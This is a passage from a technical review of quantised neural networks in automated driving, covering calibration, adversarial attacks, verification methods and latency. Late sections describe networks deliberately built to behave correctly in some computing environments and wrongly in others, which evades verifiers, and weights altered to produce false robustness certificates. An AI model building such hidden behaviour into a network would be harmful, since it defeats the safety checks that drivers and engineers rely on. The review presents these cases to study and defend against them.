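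It is unclear how much of this gain comes from repairing rounding errors. Quantisation lowered the score of ResNet-50, an older convolutional classifier, by only 0.15 points under one kind of noise, yet the adapter raised it by 7.4 points. Most of that gain must come from further training of the last layer, and the same could be true of DeiT-small. Adding the adapter to the FP32 networks would show how much of the gain comes from this training.

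ResNet-50 shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, about as much as quantising its final layer alone would save, so nearly all of its weights were probably still at full precision. Its tiny loss therefore doesn't show that convolutional networks tolerate 4-bit weights.

### When eight bits help, and when they do harm

Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, found that quantisation sometimes improves a network. They applied 16 quantisation methods to ten vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. With 8-bit weights and activations, calibration error was lower than at FP32 in nearly 40% of 20,160 tests, and in 8.5% accuracy improved as well.

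Quantisation raised calibration error by 49% in models trained on noisy web data. Applying post-training quantisation (PTQ) to the text part as well as the image part raised it by 98%, while quantisation-aware training (QAT) lowered it by 5% overall. Rescaling the final scores reduced the error of fully quantised models to 1.1% on average, compared with 6.9% at FP32. But the FP32 scores were not rescaled, so this doesn't show that quantised models are inherently better calibrated.

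The effect on robustness depended on the type of shift. Under moderate noise, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast, accuracy rose by an average of 8.9% relative to FP32. On sketches, artistic renderings and unusually difficult photographs, it fell slightly. Bouguerra and colleagues attribute both results to the loss of fine detail. Rounding errors swamp the weaker features, so the network relies more on strong, coarse ones such as overall shape. This helps under noise and blur, which destroy fine detail anyway, but hurts when the network needs that detail to recognise an object drawn in an unfamiliar style.

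Relying on coarse features also makes models worse at recognising objects in unusual surroundings, which in driving might mean a pedestrian on a motorway. Before quantisation, the models were already worse at recognising animals outside their usual surroundings. Simple PTQ widened this relative gap by 2.6 percentage points at W8A8 and by 12.5 at W4A8. A method that rotates the activations before rounding and then learns the step sizes caused no significant increase at W8A8, but still widened the gap by 4.0 points at W4A8.

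### Why the results differ

Four bits allow only 16 values instead of 256, so larger losses are to be expected. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues also report results at the highest of five disturbance severities, whereas Bouguerra and colleagues used the middle one. At the highest severity, even the FP32 version of DeiT-small misclassifies most images, and many margins are presumably small.

Some models also have more spare capacity than others. Bouguerra and colleagues deleted weights at random and found that the models least harmed by this were also least harmed by post-training quantisation (PTQ), with a correlation of 0.91. Training data mattered more than size here, as a small model trained on carefully filtered data outperformed larger ones trained on noisy data.

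The selection of results adds to the contrast. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues tabulate the corruptions that did the most damage, which makes quantisation look worse than it is on average. Bouguerra and colleagues make it look better than it is by measuring robustness only for quantised models that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on undisturbed images. They also simulated the rounding, so the results on a real chip could differ.

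### Higher precision is not better calibration

Model size alone is a poor guide to how well a model will quantise. Among Karjol and Hanna's detectors for BDD100K, the large one lost 23% of its mAP50 at INT8 and the two small ones lost less than 6%. Bouguerra and colleagues saw nearly the opposite, with large models quantising well and a small one trained on noisy data doing badly.

Karjol and Hanna's more interesting claim is that distillation transfers confidence calibration from the large detector to the small one, and that it survives quantisation. Their evidence is that the small detector with a teacher had higher precision at INT8 than the one without, at almost equal recall. The gain depended on the balance of the training loss:

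*loss = α × error against the labels + 0.3 × difference from the teacher's class scores + 0.02 × difference from the teacher's features*

Precision was 0.748 with *α* = 0.5 but 0.653 with *α* = 1, the same as without a teacher. Having a teacher was therefore not enough by itself to improve precision.

However, precision does not measure calibration. Suppose 748 of a detector's 1,000 boxes are correct, giving a precision of 0.748. An average confidence of 0.75 across all 1,000 boxes would closely match that precision, but an average of 0.95 would mean a calibration error of at least 0.20.

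The figures would be consistent even with worse calibration. Quantisation raised the distilled detector's precision and lowered its recall. If the confidence threshold stayed the same, a general drop in confidence could cause both changes, because doubtful boxes, many of them false alarms, would fall below the threshold. The two small detectors also have the same mAP50 at INT8. Because mAP50 covers all thresholds, the distilled detector's advantage probably disappears or reverses at some of them.

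Karjol and Hanna could answer the question by computing the calibration error of both versions on the images they already used, though a result for cars would also require tests on an automotive board.

### Attacks that work at both precisions

Engineers often search for adversarial examples using the FP32 network, although the car runs the INT8 one. The search follows the gradient, and rounding makes the INT8 network's gradient zero almost everywhere. An attack on the INT8 network may therefore fail because it has no gradient to follow, even if the network is just as vulnerable. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) argues that unsuitable attacks have created a false impression that quantised networks are more secure.

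Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested for this with two small networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet. These classify brain signals recorded while people imagine one of four movements. Rehman and Shafique simulated INT8 in a way that preserves usable gradients, then attacked each version directly and with altered signals computed for another version. They measured

*transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under a transferred attack) ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy under a direct attack)*

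A value of 1 means the transferred attack does as much damage as a direct one. For EEGNet at INT8, the value is (57.42 − 22.78) ÷ (57.42 − 22.57) = 0.994. The table also includes versions with half their weights pruned.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under direct attack | Transfer efficiency of FP32 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, FP32 | 57.4% | 22.8% | – |
| EEGNet, INT8 | 57.4% | 22.6% | 0.994 |
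| EEGNet, half pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% | 0.963 |
| ShallowConvNet, FP32 | 57.7% | 42.4% | – |
| ShallowConvNet, INT8 | 57.6% | 42.1% | 0.979 |
| ShallowConvNet, half pruned | 57.5% | 42.1% | 0.897 |

The attacks computed at FP32 did slightly less damage than the direct ones. They would have done more if the INT8 gradients had been unusable, so the INT8 networks were about as vulnerable as the originals. ShallowConvNet provides better evidence of this than EEGNet, because EEGNet's accuracy was already below the 25% expected from random guessing, leaving little room for a difference between versions to show.

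Rehman and Shafique also ran INT8 versions on a Jetson Orin Nano using TensorRT, which kept some operations at FP32. The board's predictions matched the simulated ones in 95% to 98% of cases. For EEGNet on clean signals, 2.6% of the predictions changed but accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, so here too most of the changes cancelled out.

These networks are much smaller than a car's detector, and the attacks altered the whole digital signal, unlike a sticker on a sign. Still, the results don't support treating INT8 as a defence. A team can search for attacks using the FP32 or simulated INT8 network, but should then test them on the engine that will run in the car.

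### Training with the right kind of noise

If rounding resembles noise, adding noise during training might make a network more tolerant of rounding. Klein compared ways of protecting networks against the noise of analog chips, which compute with physical quantities such as electric charge or light. Training with noise worked best, but only if that noise matched what the network encountered in use. Since a chip's noise changes with temperature, Klein also developed a version of this training that varies the noise strength.

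INT8 rounding does not drift with temperature, and engineers can reproduce it in training, as quantisation-aware training (QAT) does. The simulated rounding will not exactly match the hardware's if the compiler later merges layers or rounds at different points. In Bouguerra and colleagues' tests, which included weights of 8, 6 and 4 bits, post-training quantisation (PTQ) lost more than 5% of the original accuracy in 44% of cases, and QAT did so in 25%.

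A driving network has to cope with bad weather and rounding errors from quantisation at the same time, so it would make sense to simulate both in the same training run. However, Bouguerra and colleagues trained on ordinary captioned images, and Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues trained their adapter on clean images.

Choosing the sample images for PTQ carefully may also help. Yang and colleagues quantised language models to 4 bits using samples that mixed ordinary text with questions about which the original model was uncertain. A sample with 75% uncertain questions best preserved the model's decisions about whether a question had an answer. Samples with a smaller share, or with questions chosen by a different measure of uncertainty, were better for ordinary multiple-choice questions. For a detector, the equivalent would be including night and fog images with borderline detections, although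 these may also contain extreme activations that make the rounding coarser.

### Quantised policies that control a robot

When a quantised network chooses actions, a small rounding error may disappear at the next step or grow over hundreds of steps. The most extensive closed-loop tests of this used robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, the same general kind of model as Alpamayo.

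Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026), in *LoopQ*, ran four such models in more than 180,000 simulated episodes. They compared each quantised policy with the original on the same tasks, first under standard conditions and then with changes such as a moved camera, different lighting or sensor noise. One method, QuantVLA, uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. In the standard test, it reduced the success rate of a model called GR00T only slightly, from 93.0% to 92.8%. The table shows GR00T's success rates as the changes became harder.

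| Difficulty | Original | QuantVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 88.8% |
| 2 | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 43.8% |

As the margin example predicts, rounding did the most damage where the original policy already performed poorly. This damage is not inevitable at 4 bits, because simple rounding of the same layers to 4-bit weights, without rounding the activations, did not reduce GR00T's performance on the changed tasks. The 8-bit activations are an obvious possible cause of the damage, though Bukhari and colleagues could not isolate their effect.

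Errors on recorded data did not predict these losses. On the model π0.5, two 4-bit methods changed the recorded actions by 3.6% and 3.3%. On the changed tasks, the first method lost 0.1 points and the second lost 2.3. FlashDrive's small change in trajectory error on recorded drives is therefore weak evidence about how the car would drive in difficult conditions.

Bukhari and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a Jetson AGX Thor. Outcomes agreed across this board and two data-centre GPUs in 90% to 99% of episodes, so the choice of GPU had little effect on success. It did affect speed, and every 4-bit version ran slower on the Thor than the 16-bit original.

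In *VLAQuantBench* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a single small layer caused most of the damage from quantisation. The table gives the success rates of the model OpenVLA-OFT on four sets of simulated tasks, with 200 episodes each.

| Tasks | Original | 8-bit weights | 8-bit weights and activations | The same, output layer unrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 100.0% | 99.5% | 36.0% | 99.0% |
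| Object | 97.5% | 98.0% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Goal | 96.0% | 97.5% | 13.0% | 97.5% |
| Long | 92.5% | 93.5% | 64.0% | 93.5% |

The output layer directly produces the arm's movements and has only 28,672 of the model's 7.4 billion quantised weights, so leaving it unrounded takes almost no extra memory. However, π0.5 had a 97.0% success rate even with 4-bit weights and activations in its equivalent layer, compared with 99.0% for the original. Engineers therefore have to find the sensitive layers of each model.

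Testing layers one at a time can miss a failure that appears only when they are quantised together. Xu and colleagues rounded two groups of layers in π0.5 to 4-bit weights and activations. Success fell by 1.0 percentage point when they rounded one group alone, by 5.5 points for the other, and by 97.5 points when they rounded both. Setting the quantisation ranges and rescaling the activations using just two recorded episodes raised success from 1.5% to 97.5%. The one-layer-at-a-time search that Fuengfusin and colleagues used for PointPillars could overlook such an interaction, so the complete quantised network needs its own test.

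Results on physical robots differed from those in simulation. OpenVLA-OFT, which had failed badly in simulation with 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), stayed within 6 percentage points of its original success rate on a real arm. π0.5 had lost nothing in simulation with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W4A8), but on the real arm it succeeded in only 22% and 32% of attempts at two tasks, compared with 80% and 82% at W8A8. Xu and colleagues had trained the physical robots' policies separately, so the cause could be the training, the tasks or real-world conditions. Whatever the cause, a precision that works for one version of a model may fail for another.

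### Variances and ensembles after rounding

None of these studies measured a predicted variance or an ensemble's disagreement on driving data after INT8 quantisation, but it is possible to work out where rounding could do damage.

Suppose a network predicts the variance of a distance, with values up to 100 m². With a symmetric INT8 scale, the step is 100 ÷ 127 = 0.79 m². A prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5 m has a variance of 0.25 m², which rounds to zero. A system that weights its sensors by 1/*σ*² would then treat this estimate as perfect. If the network instead outputs the logarithm of the variance, with a range from −6 to 6, the step is 0.047 and rounding the output changes *σ* by at most 1.2%. Leaving the output layer in floating point avoids this rounding, but errors from earlier layers remain.

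Small random errors should have little effect on an ensemble. If five members all give an object a probability of 0.50, and rounding changes these to 0.47, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.53, their disagreement rises from zero to about 0.001 bits. By comparison, the disagreement was 0.54 bits for the unfamiliar object in the earlier five-network example.

Clipping could be more harmful. If an unfamiliar object produces activations larger than any in the sample data, INT8 quantisation reduces them to the largest value in that data. The object's features are then closer to those of ordinary objects in every member of the ensemble, and methods that measure distance from the training features give a smaller distance. Disagreement between the members could fall below the threshold for a fallback in scenes where the car needs one.

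The closest measurements come from Bouguerra and colleagues, who compared the confidence of single networks on familiar and unfamiliar photographs. In stable 8-bit models, the gap widened from 1.29 to 1.53 on their scale, which makes unfamiliar images easier to detect. With more aggressive quantisation, the confidence scores for the two groups overlapped more. A team that has an ensemble can check the effect on its own system without retraining, by running the FP32 and INT8 versions on the same recordings and counting how often each triggers the fallback in clear weather, at night and in fog.

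## Proving properties of the network that runs in the car

Comparing the FP32 and INT8 versions of a network on recorded images reveals only the differences that occur on those images. A formal proof covers every input in a defined set, including images that no camera has recorded. However, most proofs are about an ideal network with exact arithmetic, so engineers need further arguments to apply them to the network in the car.

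### The robustness property

The property that researchers most often try to prove concerns the surroundings of one image. Suppose a network assigns image *x₀* to class *c*. It is robust around *x₀* if

*score of c for x − score of j for x > 0*

for every other class *j* and every image *x* that differs from *x₀* by at most *ε* in each pixel value. This is the budget from adversarial training, but a proof covers all the permitted changes, whereas an attack tries only some of them. Unlike randomised smoothing, the proof applies to a single forward pass.

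A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. An attack search that returns "true" when it finds no adversarial example is complete, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*, because a robust network has none to find. It isn't sound, because it may miss an example that exists. Soundness matters more for a car because a wrong "true" hides a fault, whereas an "unknown" leaves the engineer with more work.

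### Interval bounds, linear bounds and exact solvers

The cheapest sound method uses intervals. It starts with the permitted range of each pixel and calculates the range of every activation, layer by layer. Suppose the last layer of a network with two classes computes

*margin of "pedestrian" over "pole" = 0.54a − 0.46b*

and the earlier layers keep the activations *a* and *b* between 0.9 and 1. The margin is lowest when *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 1, which gives 0.486 − 0.46 = 0.026. This is positive, so no permitted change turns the pedestrian into a pole.

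Intervals don't capture any connection between *a* and *b*. If both always have the same value, somewhere between 0.7 and 1, the margin is 0.08*a*, which is at least 0.056. But the interval method combines an *a* of 0.7 with a *b* of 1, which gives a minimum margin of −0.082, so it can only return "unknown".

Linear bounds keep the connection by writing each activation as a formula in the pixel values, so that shared terms can cancel. The difficulty is the function that replaces negative values with zero, known as ReLU. If its input *x* can lie anywhere from a negative *l* to a positive *u*, the function has a bend in that range, and the verifier encloses it between two parallel lines:

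*ReLU(x) lies within λx + μ ± μ, where λ = u ÷ (u − l) and μ = −ul ÷ 2(u − l)*

For inputs from −1 to 3, this gives 0.75*x* + 0.375 ± 0.375. At *x* = 0, the enclosure runs from 0 to 0.75, although the true output is 0. This excess builds up over the layers, so linear bounds can also fail to prove a true property.

Exact solvers treat the two sides of each unit's bend as separate cases. Once the solver has fixed a side for every unit, the network is linear, and a standard optimisation program can find its lowest margin. But 30 units with uncertain signs have about a billion combinations of sides. Branch-and-bound methods reduce the work by splitting a unit only where quickly computed bounds fail to prove the property.

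The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It came first among 13 tools in this year's international competition, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

### Training a network that is easy to verify

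Bounds on ordinarily trained networks are often too loose to prove anything useful. Interval training therefore includes the bounds in the loss. For each training image, the program calculates the range of every score, then combines the lowest score for the right class with the highest scores for the others:

*loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × loss(worst-case scores, label)*

where *κ* sets the weight of the second term. Unlike the search in adversarial training, the interval term can overestimate the danger but never underestimates it. Lowering it pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow.

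Provably robust networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy, while the best provably robust ones stay below 63%, according to *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that for any robust classifier, there is a floating-point network that gives identical answers and can be proved robust using interval bounds, so the gap is avoidable in principle. The proof shows only that such a network exists, so training may not find it, and it may not fit on the car's hardware.

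Interval training also works for quantised networks if the program rounds the ends of each interval as the chip would. Rounding and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers, so a range from 1.4 to 3.2 becomes 1 to 3. The straight-through gradient from quantisation-aware training (QAT) lets the weights adapt despite the rounding. The resulting bounds apply directly to the integer network if the simulated rounding matches the chip's.

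### A proof that fails after rounding

Without such training, a property proved for the FP32 network may not hold for the quantised network that runs in the car. Suppose the chip in the pedestrian example stores weights in steps of 0.1. The weights 0.54 and 0.46 then both round to 0.5, and the margin becomes 0.5*a* − 0.5*b*. With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 1, the margin is −0.05, and the network classifies the pedestrian as a pole.

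Finer steps can save the proof. If 8-bit weights cover the range from −1 to 1, each step is 1/127, or 0.0079, and rounding moves a weight by at most half of that. Since *a* and *b* are at most 1, the margin changes by at most 0.0079. It was at least 0.026, so it stays above 0.018. In general,

*lowest margin after quantisation ≥ lowest margin before − largest quantisation error in the margin*

With steps of 0.1, the error can reach 0.08, which is more than the original margin. The example rounds only two weights, but a real integer network also rounds the activations in every layer. These errors pass through all later layers, so engineers need a program to bound the total error.

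### Why integer networks need their own methods

ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Rounding an activation to 8 bits produces up to 256 flat steps with a jump between neighboring steps, and clamping adds a flat stretch at either end. Verifiers for exact numbers do not model these steps. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes alternatives, including integer programming and solvers that reason about the individual bits of each number. These methods can give exact answers but struggle with large networks.

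Using fewer bits does not make verification fundamentally easier. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that checking linear properties, such as the robustness property above, is NP-complete for quantised networks, as it is for exact ones. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly shows whether it is valid, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case. The proof translates logic puzzles into networks with parameters such as 0, ½ and 1, which even very coarse number formats can represent exactly.

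Quantisation had seemed to make verification harder still, because earlier work showed that one version of the problem is PSPACE-hard, and such problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. Alsmann and colleagues attribute this result to a richer language for properties, which can refer to single bits. But they prove that even with this language, the problem remains NP-complete for a network that is already quantised. It becomes PSPACE-hard when the bit width is also part of the problem, but a finished network in a car has a fixed bit width.

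### Bounding the quantisation error with zonotopes

In November 2026, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, published a fast way to bound the difference between an original network and its quantised version. They write each value as

*centre + m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + …*

where each *e* can be anything from −1 to 1. Values that share an *e* move together, so their common part can cancel, as with other linear bounds. The set of points that such formulas describe is a zonotope.

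In the quantised network, each activation is *clamp(round(x), 0, C)*, where *C* is the largest integer available. Clamping at zero also applies ReLU. Debbas and colleagues enclose the whole staircase function in a single strip between two parallel lines, whose shape depends on which inputs are possible. Treating rounding and clamping as two operations would add two new *e* terms per activation and loosen the bounds twice.

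| Possible inputs, from *l* to *u* | Output in the analysis | Tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| All below −0.5 | 0 | – |
| All above *C* + 0.5 | *C* | – |
| All between these thresholds | One integer if all inputs round to it, otherwise *x* ± 0.5 | round(*l*) to round(*u*) |
| On both sides of −0.5 only | Sloping strip | 0 to round(*u*) |
| On both sides of *C* + 0.5 only | Sloping strip | round(*l*) to *C* |
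| Beyond both thresholds | Sloping strip | 0 to *C* |

For example, if *x* lies between −2 and 3.2 and *C* is 63, the output lies in the strip 0.67*x* + 0.5 ± 0.83. At *x* = 3.2, the strip runs from 1.8 to 3.5, and the true output is 3. Debbas and colleagues prove that the strip always contains the true output and that no narrower strip of this kind does.

The full method works as follows:

1. Pass the set of possible inputs through the original network, using the ReLU enclosure.
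2. Pass the same set through the quantised network, using the strips in the table.
3. Subtract the first result from the second to get a range for the quantisation error in each output.
4. In the slower "constrained" version, use linear programming to apply the tighter limits from the table as well. If this takes more than two seconds for a bound, keep the looser one, which is still sound.

They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. They compared it with the symbolic mode of QEBVerif, an existing tool for the same task. The table shows the average width of the error range, where smaller is better, and the time per run for the two slower methods. The radius is the largest permitted change in each input, in steps of 1/256.

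| Radius | Width, QEBVerif | Width, constrained zonotope | Width, plain zonotope | Time, QEBVerif | Time, constrained zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.42 s | 0.09 s |
| 6 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 0.49 s | 0.17 s |
| 13 | 74 | 112 | 175 | 0.61 s | 0.41 s |
| 19 | 194 | 327 | 512 | 0.64 s | 0.54 s |
| 26 | 435 | 706 | 1,108 | 0.66 s | 0.69 s |

The plain version averaged at most 3 ms at every radius. The constrained version gave the tightest bounds at the two smallest radii. At radii of 13 and above, QEBVerif gave tighter bounds, and at 26 it was also slightly faster.

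These figures are averages over 6-, 8- and 10-bit networks, and much of the advantage comes from the 6-bit ones. At a radius of 6, the constrained version's error range was 5.1 wide with 6 bits, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif. With 8 bits the widths were 5.1 and 7.6, so the improvement for INT8 is modest. With 10 bits QEBVerif's range was narrower, at 2.8 compared with 3.7.

At a radius of 19, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between bit widths, although activation steps are 16 times finer with 10 bits than with 6. Most of the bounds' width at that radius must therefore come from looseness in the analysis rather than rounding. The method analyses the two networks separately, so their shared variation does not cancel. However, letting them share the *e* terms for the input barely changed the average width, which suggests that most of the excess builds up at the activations.

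All 150 runs used regions around the same input, and the comparison left out QEBVerif's slower, more precise mode. The experiments measured only the width of the error range, not whether the error was smaller than the network's margin, as it must be for a proof about the original network to carry over to the quantized one.

### Why the order of additions matters

Floating-point arithmetic can invalidate a proof even without quantisation. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only every second integer. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ therefore has no effect under the usual rounding, and

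*(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1*

In FP32, adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ because of rounding, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. Each unit in a network adds up many products, and their order can depend on the processor, the software library, the batch size and, with NVIDIA's compiler TensorRT, the particular build of the engine.

Sound verifiers usually guarantee that their bounds contain the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that these bounds can exclude the result a computer gets when it adds in a different order. A verifier that is sound for exact arithmetic can therefore be unsound for the deployed network.

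Szász and colleagues built networks that recognise handwritten digits normally in some computing environments and give wrong answers in others. With one software library on a CPU, one of these networks classified 98.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time, but only 0.11% in batches of ten. They tested ten verifier configurations, and all of them missed the same two of the four kinds of hidden behaviour. One of the two depended on numerical precision and appeared in at least one of the eight environments they tried. The other appeared in none of them, so missing it had no practical effect there.

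A network trained without manipulation is much less likely to behave this way. Evidence on this comes from tests of a certifier, a program that checks robustness image by image. Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote the certifier, described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), after finding programming errors in an earlier one. On a manipulated network, the earlier certifier had reported 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. They proved the new certifier's code correct, but the proof assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic.

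Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, then searched for images that the new certifier wrongly approved. For three ordinary FP32 image classifiers, the search found such errors only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. It found none on test images at the usual limits of 0.14 to 0.3. After Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the search found 24, 204 and 370 wrong certificates at those limits, although each network lost less than two points of accuracy. These errors are therefore mainly a concern when a carmaker installs weights from a source it doesn't fully trust.

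The competition organisers face the same problem when they check counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule for 2026 that counts a counterexample as definite only if it breaks the property with no tolerance in a fixed reference environment. A result within 0.0001 of breaking the property still earns points but cannot be used to prove another tool wrong. They acknowledge that borderline cases could change depending on how they are computed.

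### Proofs for the arithmetic in the car

Integers avoid the ordering problem, because integer addition gives the same result in any order unless the total overflows. A product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of more than 130,000 of them. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which uses integers with a fixed scale, as a possible way to achieve practical soundness. But many inference engines for cars use integers for only part of the network. The most accurate quantised versions of PointPillars, the lidar detector described earlier, kept up to three layers in FP16, and those layers need a floating-point analysis.

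A verifier can also follow the order of operations that the chip uses. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are sound if that order is fixed and the verifier uses the same precision and rounding rules. But the order is hard to find out, because ONNX, the usual exchange format, does not record it, and software may merge layers or switch between algorithms, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. Two builds of a TensorRT engine can differ, so the proof would have to be for one build, and the verifier would need details of every implementation in it. The proof would also hold only while the weights in memory stay the same, and a flipped bit would change them.

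Murray offers a method that doesn't need to know the order. It uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, an upper limit on how fast the margin can change as the input changes. With exact arithmetic, the network is robust if the margin is greater than *Lε*. For floating-point arithmetic, the condition becomes

*computed margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0*

where *E₁* bounds the rounding error for the image itself and *E₂* bounds it for every other image within *ε*. If the margin is 2.0, *L* is 4 and *ε* is 0.3, the two errors together must be less than 0.8. The error bounds depend on the number format, the weights and the length of each sum, and they hold for any order of addition. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, though that version covers only one order.

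The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the certifier approved. In the last column, Murray tightened the error bounds by comparing the FP32 network with a 64-bit run.

| Test set | Exact arithmetic assumed | FP32 | FP32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Clothing | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

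Accounting for rounding lowered the score of Murray's certifier slightly on the two simpler tasks and a lot on CIFAR-10. The certifier still did much better on CIFAR-10 than ERAN, a verifier that tracks rounding separately for each product. ERAN's score there fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though Murray counted only part of ERAN's rounding error. Murray's certifier took at most 16 ms per image on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network.

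At FP16, neither method certified any images. The bound on relative error grows with the number of products in a sum, and it exceeds 100% for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. This matters for cars because FP16 is a common choice for layers too sensitive for INT8. Some chips multiply in FP16 but add in the more accurate FP32, a case Murray leaves to future work. The certifier also handles only fully connected networks, while camera detectors mostly use convolutions.

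### Verified networks and driving detectors

The first three networks in this table were among the competition's 2026 benchmarks. The detector is Karjol and Hanna's small one, and its number of inputs is for a 640 × 640 pixel colour image.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can change |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | 5 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 1–150,528 |
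| Small pedestrian detector | 11.2 million | About 1.2 million |

VGG-16 has more parameters than the detector, but only one pixel can change in some of its benchmark problems. Proofs become harder as more inputs can change, because more units then have uncertain signs. The traffic-sign networks are easier to run on weak hardware than ordinary networks, since nearly all their weights are −1 or +1.

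The competition includes more complicated designs only in reduced form. Its two vision transformers, which use attention, have two and three layers and classify about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The verifiers had 100 seconds per image to prove robustness to changes of 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for attacks. The organisers also included a simplified version of the YOLO detector. A full detector is harder to verify because it produces many boxes, and the property has to cover their positions as well as their classes.

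Lipschitz methods scale further. Murray cites work that applies them to networks with billions of parameters, but these networks need special training, and the certificates generally assume exact arithmetic. At 100 seconds per image, checking the 10,000 BDD100K images that Karjol and Hanna used for scoring would take one computer about 12 days. That is feasible before a car goes on sale, but it would cover only inputs close to those 10,000 images.

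### Fog and new kinds of vehicle

Fog changes pixel values far more than the usual budgets allow. For example, a pedestrian 50 m away might wear a dark coat with a pixel value of 40, in fog with a value of 200. By the fog formula given earlier, a visibility of 150 m raises the coat's value to about 141, a change of about 101. A budget of 8 covers the change only if visibility is at least 2.9 km, when there is barely any haze.

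Engineers could instead keep the scene fixed and vary only the fog density. Each foggy version of an image would then depend on one number, and the verifier would only have to bound the margin for densities from zero to some maximum. The proof would cover only fog as the formula describes it. Mohamed and Huang's detectors improved on simulated fog but not on real fog, so a detector with such a proof could still fail on a foggy road.

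One competition benchmark uses a similar idea for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A generator network produces the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier has to handle only these four inputs, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce.

Engineers have no formula for a new kind of vehicle and no known image of one to start from. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications usually cover small regions around known inputs because nobody can define mathematically which images a network will encounter. Adding a photograph of the vehicle to the test set would make a proof possible, but the robustness property requires only that the network's answer stays the same. If the network mistakes the vehicle for a pole, a verifier may prove that it will keep doing so under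 every permitted change. In one of Murray's tests, on particle physics data, the certifier approved 77% of the cases at FP32, but the network's answer was also correct in only 59%.

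## Deadlines and hardware faults

A proof about a network's outputs doesn't bound the time needed to compute them, and it no longer applies if a fault changes a stored weight. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that outputs arrive in time and that hardware faults don't corrupt them.

### Correct answers that arrive too late

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff*, include the delay *L* between camera and brakes in the stopping distance:

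*stopping distance = v² ÷ 2a + vL*

where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. At 60 mph and 6 m/s², braking takes 60 m and every 100 ms of delay adds 2.7 m. Suppose a car would stop just short of a pedestrian if its detector answered on schedule. If the same correct answer comes 100 ms late, the car hits the pedestrian at about 13 mph, and if it comes 200 ms late, at 18 mph.

Weng and Yun also added delays to a camera-based driving network in the CARLA simulator. With delays of up to 100 ms, the network completed at least 92% of its routes. At 150 ms collisions rose sharply, and at 200 ms it completed at most 8% of routes and collided in at least 83% of runs. The network updated its commands less often at the longer delays, so these results reflect both the delay and the slower updates.

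A camera frame that arrives much too late is no more useful than a lost one. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests in which a driving system ran on a Jetson board connected to a simulator and some camera frames were missing. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Frames dropped | Sharp turn | Following a car | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.0 | 99.6 | 97.1 |
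| 2% | 99.6 | 99.6 | 87.5 |
| 5% | 96.3 | 97.9 | 73.8 |
| 10% | 88.8 | 94.2 | 54.6 |

Overtaking suffered most, probably because the positions of other vehicles change quickly and the car has to time its move by them.

### Average, slowest observed frame and proved limit

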